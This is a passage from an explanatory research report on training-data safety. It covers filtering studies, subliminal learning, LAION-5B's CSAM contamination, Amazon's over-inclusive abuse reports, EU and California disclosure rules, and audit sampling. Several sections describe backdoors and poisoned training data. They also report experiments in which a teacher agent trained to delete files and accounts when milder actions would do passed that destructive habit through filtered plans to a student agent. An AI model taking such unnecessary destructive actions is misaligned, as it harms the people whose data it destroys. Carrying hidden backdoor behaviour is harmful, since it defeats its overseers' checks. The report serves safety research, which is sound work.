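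The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images had a larger effect in a dataset of 1 million than in one of 8 million. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share, probably because clean documents almost never include the trigger. Ordinary pictures, by contrast, do influence how a model responds to a request for a violent scene. A larger clean dataset can therefore dilute common web content without diluting planted material.

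A world generator probably combines concepts too, because it has to produce scenes that nobody filmed. The rate at which it would produce forbidden scenes after filtering is unknown and may differ from the rates for still images.

When a world changes as the agent acts, harmless things in it can also combine into something harmful over time. A simulated home may contain a kitchen knife and a toddler, and every early frame may look normal, because the danger arises only when the agent leaves the knife within the child's reach. In a simulated office, where patient records, an email program and a stranger's address are all reasonable things to find, an agent could email a patient's records to the stranger. To detect the problem, software would have to check what the agent did with the records, and somebody would first have to write a rule about them.

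### How much filtering changes a trained model

The case for filtering is fairly strong for factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their simplest filter removed every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the corpus. A second version used a classifier during the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

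The filtered models did much worse than the others on tests of the removed subject and about as well on unrelated tests. The team then tried to teach them the subject with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models that had received only safety training afterwards. An attacker could recover less because the filtered models had never learned the material.

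Models trained on filtered data could still use the removed information if somebody put it in the prompt. Another safety method helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and prompts that supplied the information. O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone is not enough for models that people can download.

The effect in Anthropic's study was smaller. Chen and colleagues reported that filtering reduced harmful knowledge by 33%, measured against the 25% that a model would score by guessing on a multiple-choice test. The score itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%:

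1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = about 33%.

The unfiltered model scored not far above chance, so the test gives only a rough idea of how the filter would affect a more capable one.

More recent work suggests that filtering could become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless test case and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, while harming other abilities less. Their largest filtered models would need about 7,000 times as much computing power as unfiltered models to reach the same medical ability.

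Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative to filtering that keeps the data but confines what a model learns about a subject such as virology to a separate module, which the developer can later delete. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. Both methods may fail to remove dangerous knowledge cleanly if it is too closely tied to ordinary knowledge.

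The main evidence against filtering concerns toxic language. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. They varied the forum's share from 0% to 25% and kept the amount of C4 text the same. More 4chan text made the models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to locate among their internal signals. The researchers used those signals to steer the models away from toxic text as they wrote. After steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none.

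This is a good argument against assuming that cleaner data always leads to a safer product, but the benefit depends on the steering. Anyone who downloads such a model and runs it without steering gets a more toxic model than one trained on C4 alone.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the results. A dangerous laboratory method is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents is unlikely to work it out. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge and can develop from many kinds of text. Training on examples may even help a model recognise and avoid the behaviour. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits the language-model experiments better than a general claim that bad data is harmful, or that it is useful.

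*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a small sample of Common Crawl with five quality-filtered versions of it. When models were large enough and trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample produced the best results. Large models even improved when given extra pages with the words in random order. The experiment measured how well models predicted text, so it doesn't show that abuse images or planted documents are harmless. But it suggests that removing too much data could harm performance more as computing power grows.

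Mohri and colleagues say false content that looks like good content could still do damage. They found little of it in Common Crawl, but a world model could produce a lot of it, such as the cup that vanishes from a closed cupboard.

An agent's training also mostly shapes how it tends to act. If filtering removes knowledge more reliably than tendencies, removing bad examples from an agent's training will be less reliable than removing a dangerous subject from a language model's training data.

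### Traits that pass through filtered data

A model can pick up another model's habits from data in which a filter finds nothing wrong. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
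2. Software discards any answer with anything in it besides numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction about cats, trains on the remaining numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student started as the same base model. They suggest that the teacher's preference for cats slightly changes how it writes numbers. When an identical model learns to write numbers the same way, its parameters move in a similar direction, and it can acquire the preference too. The same numbers would usually move a different model's parameters in a different direction.

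Two later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to a model, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also varied with the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in 12.9% when the researchers left them out.

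*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after training all the parameters of a small model. The teacher and student did not need to share a base model, though sharing one made a large difference. When they shared one, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group. When their base models had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, and the typical increase in preference was much smaller.

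One experiment helps explain why a filter can miss the signal. Researchers counted how often a teacher model used each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In one family of models, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference. No single list would look suspicious, even to a careful person, because the information was in how often each number appeared across all the lists.

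Dang and colleagues provide the evidence closest to agent training. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts when milder actions would do, then had it write plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. A word filter discarded every plan that mentioned a destructive action. They trained a student on the remaining plans and tested it on tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary. In one version of the test, the student only chose an action, and in another it could investigate first and its actions took effect.

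| Agent | Destructive first choice | Attempts ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to use reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The team also had a language model check the plans that survived the filter. The model removed only one of 1,200, and the student picked up the bad habit just as strongly. The share of destructive first choices ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across repeated runs, so the averages are uncertain. The effect was weaker but still present on average when the student came from a different model family.

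Filtering may itself have passed on some information, because in three runs it kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the teacher's 400 plans, which left an unusual selection of tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger teachers passed on the habit even when the filter kept most of their plans.

It is unclear how far this applies to generated worlds. The student models in these experiments learned to imitate a teacher model's output. An agent in a text world usually learns from its own actions and rewards, and doesn't have to imitate the simulator's text. A simulator with odd preferences might therefore pass on less of them than a teacher would. The risk is more direct when a developer first trains an agent on recordings of another model's attempts, a common way to make a smaller and cheaper agent.

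A student may not need to copy the teacher's text to acquire its preference. In a second set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each possible next word. The student still acquired the teacher's preference, and sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. These experiments did not test whether a reward, which contains much less information than a full set of probabilities, could have a similar effect.

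Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both the teacher and the student behave in ambiguous situations, instead of relying on inspection of the data passed between them. This requires a record of which model produced the data, since it may be impossible to tell from the filtered text.

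## Documentation and the record of where data came from

Dang and colleagues advise testing the model that produced a set of training data, but this advice is useful only if somebody recorded which model it was. Dataset makers keep two kinds of record that can help identify it. Documentation describes a dataset as a whole, including its purpose, sources and known faults. Provenance records where each item came from and what people or software did to it.

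A dataset can have documentation without provenance (a record of where each item came from), or the reverse. OpenAI explained that it had built GPT-2's corpus from pages linked on Reddit, but Gehman and colleagues needed an open replica with web addresses to trace where individual documents had circulated. C4 had a web address for every page from the start, but little had been written about what the pages contained until Dodge and colleagues described them. When something goes wrong, a developer may learn from the documentation that the dataset is likely to have the problem, and can use provenance to help find the items responsible.

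### Datasheets and documentation debt

The best-known format for documentation comes from *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018. Electronics manufacturers supply even simple components with a datasheet that lists their characteristics and recommended uses, and Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to do the same. Their questions cover why the makers created the dataset, how they collected it, what others should use it for, and who will maintain it. They advised against automating the answers because they wanted makers to think about their choices.

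In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for when developers have an undocumented dataset that has become too large to document. They recommended that developers budget for documentation in advance and collect only as much data as that budget lets them document.

The makers of the largest web corpora did not limit themselves to text they could document. Elazar and colleagues later documented some of it by searching the corpora, which was possible only because the text still existed. If nobody stores an agent's attempts in Genie 3, no later researcher can document them.

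### The LAION-5B datasheet

LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even though its makers published it with a datasheet of 59 questions and answers, which makes it a good test of what documentation can do.

| Subject of the question | LAION's answer | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | Possible, if somebody had put it on a public website | An artist found photographs from a medical procedure |
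| Ethical review | A university said the work needed none, and a conference's reviewers found no serious issues | Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM |
| Legal restrictions on individual items | None | Some links led to images that are illegal to possess |
| Use in products | Never in its current state | Developers trained Stable Diffusion on part of it |
| Updates | None planned, apart from removals on request | LAION withdrew the dataset and released a repaired version |

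In the datasheet, Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset included sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, which they had kept for safety researchers and others who wanted to improve the data. They added that their safety tags were imperfect, and that putting a model into production with the data as it stood was "neither safe nor responsible". Elsewhere in the same appendix, they wrote that the tags removed almost all unsafe search results, which gave confidence that a generative model trained on the data would not produce "unexpectedly unsafe images". A developer could have found support in the appendix for treating the data as either safe or unsafe to train on.

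The datasheet doesn't mention CSAM. The makers could not have said how many such images the dataset included, or which ones, because nobody had compared it with lists of known abuse images. They could answer Gebru and colleagues' questions from what they already knew, without searching for anything. They also couldn't describe pictures that website owners might later put at the linked addresses.

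However, LAION knew that it had tried to filter out abuse images and could not be sure of the result. Vencu had said so in the group's public chat in 2021. Schuhmann and colleagues mentioned filtering illegal content in the main text of the paper and warned that harmful images were likely to get past automated filters. Repeating this in the datasheet would have taken a sentence or two.

The question closest to this subject was whether export controls or "other regulatory restrictions" applied to the dataset or to individual items. LAION answered "No." The question was probably meant to cover trade rules, but the answer was wrong for any link that led to an illegal image.

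Documentation can inform careful readers, but a more complete datasheet might not have changed much. LAION's clearest warning was against using the dataset in products, and developers ignored it.

### How LAION's file hashes became useful

LAION's provenance records were more useful in practice than its datasheet. In 2022, the record for each item in LAION-5B contained an identification number, the image's web address, caption and dimensions, and several scores from software, but no fingerprint of the image itself. The address shows where an image was, but the website's owner can put a different one there at any time.

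After Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply an attacker could swap the pictures that LAION's dataset links to, LAION computed a hash of each image in March 2023. Developers can hash each picture they download and discard it if the hashes don't match, which keeps swapped pictures out of their training data.

The next year, LAION used the hashes to remove the 2,236 links to suspected CSAM without opening any of the links, although it had not made the hashes for that purpose.

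The two types of hash that LAION mentions are 16 and 20 bytes long, so storing both for 5.85 billion images takes about 210 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The records also let people who had already copied the dataset compare their list with the repaired one and delete every entry that the repaired list no longer contained.

A year after the crawl, nobody can hash a picture that has since disappeared unless somebody kept a copy. The safest time to hash a file is therefore when it first arrives, before anyone knows what the hash will be needed for.

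### Amazon's million reports

Amazon also found abuse images by matching hashes, but its reports gave investigators nothing to follow up.

US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In July 2025 The New York Times reported that the tipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. About 380,000 of the 485,000 came from Amazon. As the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the newspaper claimed in its headline that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and the news media described the figures that way for the next half-year.

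In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) gave the real explanation. Amazon had been scanning web data before training its models, and its software had reported every file that seemed to match a known abuse image. According to The Star's fuller version of the story, *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon said none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the AI-related reports in those six months therefore did not involve AI-generated images.

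Most of them had nothing to do with abuse either. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" and expected many false positives. Perceptual fingerprints, unlike exact hashes, can be more or less alike, and a loose threshold counts two pictures as a match when their fingerprints are only roughly similar.

People at Amazon later checked the whole year's reports. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) stated that its software had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025 and that 4,376 of them were confirmed CSAM:

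4,376 ÷ 1,098,047 = about 0.4%, or one in 251.

The company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. It didn't give a separate figure for the first half of the year, but at the same rate the 380,000 reports would have included only about 1,500 real cases.

A loose threshold was sensible for filtering. Amazon said in its transparency report for 2025 that it had scanned billions of pieces of content, so losing a million harmless files would hardly have affected its models. The same threshold was less suitable for reporting, because it sent those files to child-protection staff as suspected crimes. Assuming ten seconds per file, one person could have checked them all in about a year and a half of working time, and a small team could have finished before the reports went out.

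The genuine cases were not much use to investigators either. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's complaint that it could act on none of the 1.1 million reports because the reports had no information about a location or suspect. A contact at NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon also had not supplied the files or their hashes. Without a source, NCMEC couldn't ask a website to take an image down, and the police had nowhere to start looking for the child or the abuser.

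Amazon defended itself by saying it had been open about this limitation. In a statement to Engadget, reported in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026), it said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable, because the data came from third parties. It had set up a separate channel to keep them from interfering with its other reports. US law also did not require the extra detail.

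This is reasonable for suspects, because a company that scans a web crawl has no customer to name, unlike a photo-storage service, which knows who uploaded each file. It is less convincing for web addresses, since a crawler needs an address to fetch a file. In January Amazon said it did not have the data for an actionable report, but by April it had supplied NCMEC with addresses for the confirmed images "where available". Amazon evidently still had some of the addresses or was able to recover them, so it could probably have included some in its original reports.

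NCMEC's figures for other companies suggest that Amazon's data was not unusually bad. Fallon McNulty, who runs the tipline, told Bloomberg that the other companies had made only a "handful" of reports and had given more detail about where the material came from. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later put those companies' total at more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data. That is about 1% of the number Amazon sent, but nearly three times the number it confirmed. The comparison is rough, because one report can cover several files and the other companies' reports may include mistakes too, but Amazon seems to have stood out mainly because of its threshold.

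Pfefferkorn also blamed NCMEC. Its form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for AI-generated images, for real images in training data and for users' requests to a chatbot. NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways, but it published the totals without explaining them. NCMEC replied that it was slowly modernising the system, but that no form could help if companies chose to leave out the details. Both criticisms are fair, because the misunderstanding could have been prevented either by a short note from Amazon or by NCMEC asking why one company's reports had suddenly multiplied.

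By August 2026, Amazon had started to have people confirm each match before reporting it, and its reports included the file, its name and its web address. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) credits these changes to the committee chairman's inquiry.

Generated worlds would make that single tick box even more confusing. If a world model produced an abusive scene while an agent was practising, the scene would be both AI-generated and training data, and it would have no web address. A useful report would need to identify the world model, the description it was given, and any known photograph the scene resembled, since a close resemblance might mean that the photograph was in the world model's own training data.

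### What the EU and California require

Two recent laws make developers publish information about their training data. Both require documentation and neither requires provenance for individual items.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training content using an official form. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, and describe any user data, any synthetic (AI-generated) data, and how they removed illegal content. They don't have to give the exact mix of sources or identify individual works.

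The questions about synthetic data are mostly about which model produced it. If the model was a general-purpose one already on the market, the provider only has to name it. If it was another model, such as an unreleased one of the provider's own, the provider must give some information about it. This can include a general description of the model's training data, if the provider knows what that data was and people need the description to exercise their legal rights.

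California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems made available to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of items, whether the data contains personal information, and what cleaning they did. They must also state whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to explain its purpose.

| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
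|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it | Whether the developer used it |
| Later stages of training | Included | Fine-tuning included |
| List of training worlds or tasks | Not required | Not required |
| How the developer scored attempts | Not required | Not required |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

It is partly a matter of interpretation whether either law covers reinforcement learning environments, the worlds in which an agent practises for reward. The Commission's notice covers every stage of training, so text or images from a generated world would probably count. But its passages on scope and synthetic data don't mention environments, attempts or rewards. A developer who used Wang and colleagues' code worlds could name GPT-5 as the model that wrote them without disclosing that more than a tenth of the tasks were impossible.

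California's law is harder to apply. It defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That definition fits a program that produces imitation customer records from real ones, but less clearly fits a virtual candy store that Genie generated from one sentence.

Some agents may not be covered by either the EU rule or the California law. The EU rule applies only to general-purpose models on the European market, and the Commission's guidelines list a model built just to play chess or video games as an example that doesn't qualify. The California law applies to AI that generates content such as text or video. It would probably cover a world model offered to the public, but it might not cover a warehouse robot's policy, which outputs movements.

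Few companies had complied with the EU rule by early 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries and had found only five by 12 January. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released new models since the rule took effect. The EU's AI Office was due to start enforcing the rule on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

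California's law has no penalty of its own. The AI company xAI sued to block it shortly before it took effect, arguing that the disclosures would reveal trade secrets.

Even if every company complied, the summaries would have much the same weakness as LAION's datasheet. A reader could learn from them that an agent had practised in generated worlds, but not what had happened in those worlds.

### A record for replaying a generated world

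To find out what an agent experienced, a developer needs provenance for each attempt. The most complete kind would let someone run the attempt again and see the same thing. For a video world such as Genie's, the developer would have to keep at least the following:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the generator and its software | An update can change every scene |
| The text description or opening image | It sets up the scene |
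| The random seed and other settings | The same description can otherwise produce a different store |
| Each of the agent's actions, with its timing | Later frames depend on them |
| Instructions from any other model | In Genie 4, a Gemini model can change what happens next |
| The version of the agent's policy | It shows which agent was acting |
| The reward model's version, rubric and score | They show which behaviour the training encouraged |
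| When the attempt was used in training | It shows which later versions of the agent learned from it |

A random seed is the number from which a program produces its random choices, so reusing the seed gives the same choices. The developer has to store the original score because rerunning the scorer may not reproduce it, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-5.1.

The last row of the table matters most if somebody finds a fault later. Suppose a developer learns that one version of a generator often made objects vanish from closed cupboards. With this record, the developer could find every attempt made with that version, restore a copy of the agent saved before it learned from them, and continue training without them. Without it, the developer would have to start again or hope the damage was small.

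Even with all of this, the replay may not be exact, because computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps only four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

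Graphics processors keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on the hardware and on how many requests they are handling at once. This creates a tiny difference in one frame, which can grow because the generator uses each frame to produce the next. After a minute, a shelf might be in a slightly different place, and the recorded actions would make the agent walk into it. Developers can force the processors to add in a fixed order, but this usually makes them slower.

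If a developer rents access to another company's generator, that company may update or withdraw it. Knowing the version number then won't help the developer run the original version again.

The alternative is to store what the agent saw. The actions from a ten-minute attempt might take up about 60 kilobytes, assuming ten actions a second and ten bytes for each, so a million attempts would need 60 gigabytes. Video at five megabits a second takes far more:

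5 megabits × 600 seconds ÷ 8 = 375 megabytes per attempt, or 375 terabytes for a million.

That is slightly more than a single Common Crawl snapshot. At an assumed 20 dollars per terabyte per month, storing it would cost about 7,500 dollars a month, which a company that trains large models can afford. Compressed video also loses fine detail, so it might not preserve a faint pattern that affected the agent but no person would see. Keeping the original frames would avoid this but take many times as much space.

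LAION's experience is a good reason to hash each recording as soon as it is made. Developers can later use the hash to check that nobody has altered the file, and can compare it with lists compiled after the recording was made. A replay with even a tiny rounding difference would produce a different hash.

Other kinds of world are easier to record. A text world's transcript already includes everything the agent read, so there is little need to generate that text again. In a code world, the program, the starting database and the agent's actions are usually enough for a replay. Systems like Agent-World change their worlds during training, so a datasheet written on the first day would soon be out of date. The records should therefore include every version of the world.

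### What a complete log leaves out

A reader could tell from a perfect log which version of a generator made a cup vanish and when, but not why the generator had learned to do that.

When Amazon's software found a real abuse image, the file was a copy of something on a website, so there was an address to look for. A generated frame has no such source, because it depends on parameters that all the training videos helped to set. The log would look the same whether the cup vanished because the training videos had few shots of closed cupboards, because some of them were badly edited, or because the generator can't keep track of objects it no longer shows.

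Planted material would also be hard to trace. If an attacker had put clips in the generator's training data to create a backdoor, a log of the agent's practice might show a strange event each time the trigger appeared. Someone who already suspected a backdoor could use the log to test that suspicion, but not to find the clips. A photograph taken without consent is even harder to trace, because parts of it could influence thousands of ordinary scenes without appearing in any of them.

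A generator needs its own documentation and a record of where its training videos came from, and its developer needs to create both while collecting the videos. Anyone who trains an agent in another company's generator depends on the records that company kept and is willing to share. Under the EU rules, if the generator is a general-purpose model already on the market, the agent's developer may only need to name it. A reader would then have to look for the generator's own training data summary, which might not be due until August 2027 and would not list individual videos.

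## Auditing by sampling, search and outside inspection

Records help only if somebody examines them. An audit is a systematic examination of a dataset, a generator or a training run, often by someone other than its maker. Auditors of web data either sampled it at random or searched it for something specific. Random sampling measures common faults well, but it would have been a poor way to find the abuse images in LAION-5B.

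### How many items a random sample needs

Suppose that a share p of a dataset's items is bad. One randomly chosen item is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one bad item is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a very small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so:

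n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

Outside organisations validated 1,008 abuse images among the 5.8 billion entries in LAION-5B, which is about one in 5.8 million. An auditor would need about 17 million random images for a 95% chance of seeing one of them. The same formula gives much smaller samples for more common faults:

| Fault | How common | Sample for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful caption in LAION-2B-en | 1 in 290 | 870 |
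| Reported abuse image in NudeNet | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Working password or key in Common Crawl | 1 in 224,000 | 670,000 |
| Suspected abuse image in LAION-5B | 1 in 1.8 million | 5.4 million |
| Validated abuse image in LAION-5B | 1 in 5.8 million | 17 million |

Software could check 17 million images in 40 days at PhotoDNA's default speed of five queries a second. But even if the service recognised every abuse image, the auditor would find only three on average, which is too few to estimate the total. Estimating the total to within about 20% would require finding roughly 100 abuse images, which would mean checking about 575 million images, or a tenth of the dataset. That would take more than three and a half years.

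A clean sample is also weak evidence that a dataset is clean. An auditor who finds no bad items in a sample of n can be 95% confident only that bad items make up less than about 3 ÷ n of the dataset. If none of the 3,456 samples that LAION checked by hand in 2021 was an abuse image, the full dataset of 413 million could still have contained up to about 360,000.

Sampling works very well for common faults. Birhane and colleagues estimated that between 0.341% and 0.347% of captions in LAION-2B-en are hateful, a range that doesn't account for classifier errors. The measured rate in each of the dataset's 128 files was between 0.297% and 0.382%, so any one file would have given a fair estimate for the rest.

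The same audit also shows the risk of applying a sample's result to a different dataset, even one built by the same volunteers from the same web crawl. A forecast based on the high end of the estimate for LAION-400M would have put the number of such captions in LAION-2B-en at 7.1 million, but sampling the larger dataset directly gave 7.9 to 8.6 million.

### Directed search

Thiel's team found abuse images because it started with the entries that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe. If all 1,008 validated images were among the roughly 32 million entries the team examined, about one entry in 32,000 was an abuse image. A random sample of 95,000 of those entries would then have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

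Searching for images similar to the first matches further reduced the number of images to check by a wide margin. In the segment of the dataset that MediaPost described, PhotoDNA matched about one in 22 of the similar images that were still online. At that rate, checking 65 images gives a 95% chance of finding at least one match.

LAION had built both aids for other purposes. It published the safety scores so that users could remove pornography, and CLIP's lists of numbers let people search the dataset by subject. The classifier was too inaccurate to make the dataset safe, but it helped investigators decide where to start. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's use of a classifier was "definitely helpful to this research". Without the scores and the index, the team would first have had to download and analyse billions of images, some of them illegal to possess.

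A directed search can prove that something is present, but it can't rule out anything else or give a reliable total. Thiel said that most of the abuse images the team found had scores above 90%. The team was bound to find more of them there because it began with high-scoring images, though the pattern may also hold for abuse images in general. LAION later relied on a similar pattern to decide which other images to remove from the repaired dataset. An auditor could test the pattern by sampling low-scoring images at random, but would again need millions of them.

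Audits also go out of date. Many of the abuse images were on large social media and hosting platforms, some of which scan every new upload for known abuse images. According to Thiel, people had posted the images before the platforms began scanning, or before the images were added to a list of known ones. He recommended that platforms rescan what they already store. Makers of training datasets have the same reason to repeat their checks after release, because the lists keep growing.

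### Open release and closed corpora

LAION argues that open release is the safest way to handle a dataset, because anyone can inspect it and help correct it. On this view, open release worked as intended when problems in LAION-5B were found and fixed. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, also wanted open release to keep a few powerful companies from controlling AI.

Critics reply that the inspection came too late. *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes Thiel as saying that a scrape of the whole internet should have stayed within "a research operation, if anything", and that LAION should not have released it without far more careful checking. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection similarly said "We can't take that back" about the older version of Stable Diffusion.

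Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, proposed making anyone who releases unvetted web-scale data strictly liable, meaning legally responsible for the harm even if they were not careless and did not intend it. Gupta also blamed NeurIPS, the AI conference that gave the LAION-5B paper an award. LAION wrote in its datasheet that the NeurIPS reviewers had found no serious issues. According to Gupta, the reviewers raised severe concerns about harmful and copyrighted material, but the ethics reviewers recommended acceptance because LAION would have distributed the dataset anyway.

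The ethics reviewers were probably right that rejecting the paper would not have stopped the dataset's release. But they could have asked LAION to compare its images with a child-protection charity's list of known abuse images first. That would have delayed the paper somewhat and removed many of those images before most people downloaded the dataset.

Thiel partly agrees with both sides. He told Hendrix that his team could do its analysis only because LAION had been open about its data, and he wanted companies with closed datasets to make them publicly auditable too. The audit did depend on access to the data, but a dataset doesn't have to be public for auditors to examine it. LAION could have let a charity check the image fingerprints privately before publishing the dataset. It now requires people who want the repaired dataset to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

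The critics therefore have the stronger case on the order of events, while LAION has the stronger case on what happens when outsiders cannot inspect a dataset. Outsiders have never audited the closed corpora in a comparable way. Birhane and colleagues list several image datasets that Google and OpenAI used for well-known models but never opened to independent inspection. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but could not check.

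The public learns about closed training data mostly from the companies that hold it, as with Amazon's scans of its own data. Birhane and colleagues consider such self-audits useful but less credible than independent ones. Independent auditors also need money for storage and computing power. The images and captions of LAION-2B-en take up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane and colleagues want funders and regulators to help pay for the computing power.

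This difference gives companies a reason to publish less. LAION was publicly embarrassed because it had released enough information for others to find its mistakes. A company with equally bad data that disclosed nothing about it would have faced no such report. Thiel noticed something similar in newer versions of Stable Diffusion, which had better safety measures but less information about their training.

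Gupta mentions zero-knowledge proofs of training as a possible way to avoid choosing between keeping training data secret and releasing it. A developer would give an auditor a mathematical proof that the model was trained on a particular dataset and that nothing in the dataset matched a list of known abuse images. The auditor could verify the proof without seeing the data. Gupta presents this as promising but unfinished. It would miss abuse images that nobody has reported, because they would not be on the list.

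### Warning the maker first

LAION complained that it learned of the findings from a news outlet, Bloomberg, a day before publication, which raises the question of whom auditors should tell first. 404 Media also had the study in advance. Gizmodo reported that LAION withdrew the dataset after receiving an embargoed copy of the study. That copy could have come from a journalist, which would be consistent with LAION's account.

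Thiel told Hendrix that the outside researcher whose tip started the investigation had already reported the suspected images elsewhere but couldn't get anyone to act. This helps to explain Stanford's caution, though Thiel didn't offer it as a reply to LAION. He didn't say whom the researcher had contacted, so his account doesn't show that LAION ignored a warning.

A private warning with a short deadline would probably have been better than silence or an open-ended wait. LAION took the dataset down on the day it learned of the report, which suggests it would have acted on evidence from Stanford. If it had not, Stanford could have published when the deadline passed.

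Private warnings may be more useful for a generated training world than for LAION-5B. Many people already had copies of the dataset, and a warning to LAION would not have changed those copies. A company that runs a world generator on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once, though it would still have to tell developers who had already trained agents in the faulty version.

### What auditors may lawfully examine

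Auditors can keep and share examples of most kinds of contamination, but doing so with abuse images can be a crime. Thiel told Hendrix that this was partly why the evidence about LAION-5B remained anecdotal for so long. His team got around this by sending only web addresses to organisations and services that could check the images.

This doesn't work for a generator, because an illegal scene has no address to check until someone produces it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that asking a model for abuse images in order to test it breaks US law. Researchers also have no standard set of test material. Even where testing is lawful, exposure to such images can cause lasting psychological harm.

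Kale and colleagues call for image-free auditing, which would assess what a model can produce without making it produce anything. One unexplored approach would be to examine the model's parameters for signs that it can combine children with sexual content. For now, a lawful auditor can test harmless combinations, such as a child wearing glasses, but has to guess how well the results apply to illegal ones.

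The United Kingdom has passed a law that could allow some direct testing. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (November 2025), the government explained that existing law either prevented companies from testing whether a model could produce abuse images or put them at serious legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed. The legal defence it proposed would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

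The defence requires several steps:

1. A government minister drafts regulations that set out the defence.
2. Parliament approves the regulations.
3. The minister authorises particular people or organisations, and can attach conditions to their testing.
4. An authorised tester who stays within the rules has a defence to the listed offences. The regulations can also create a fine for breaking the conditions.

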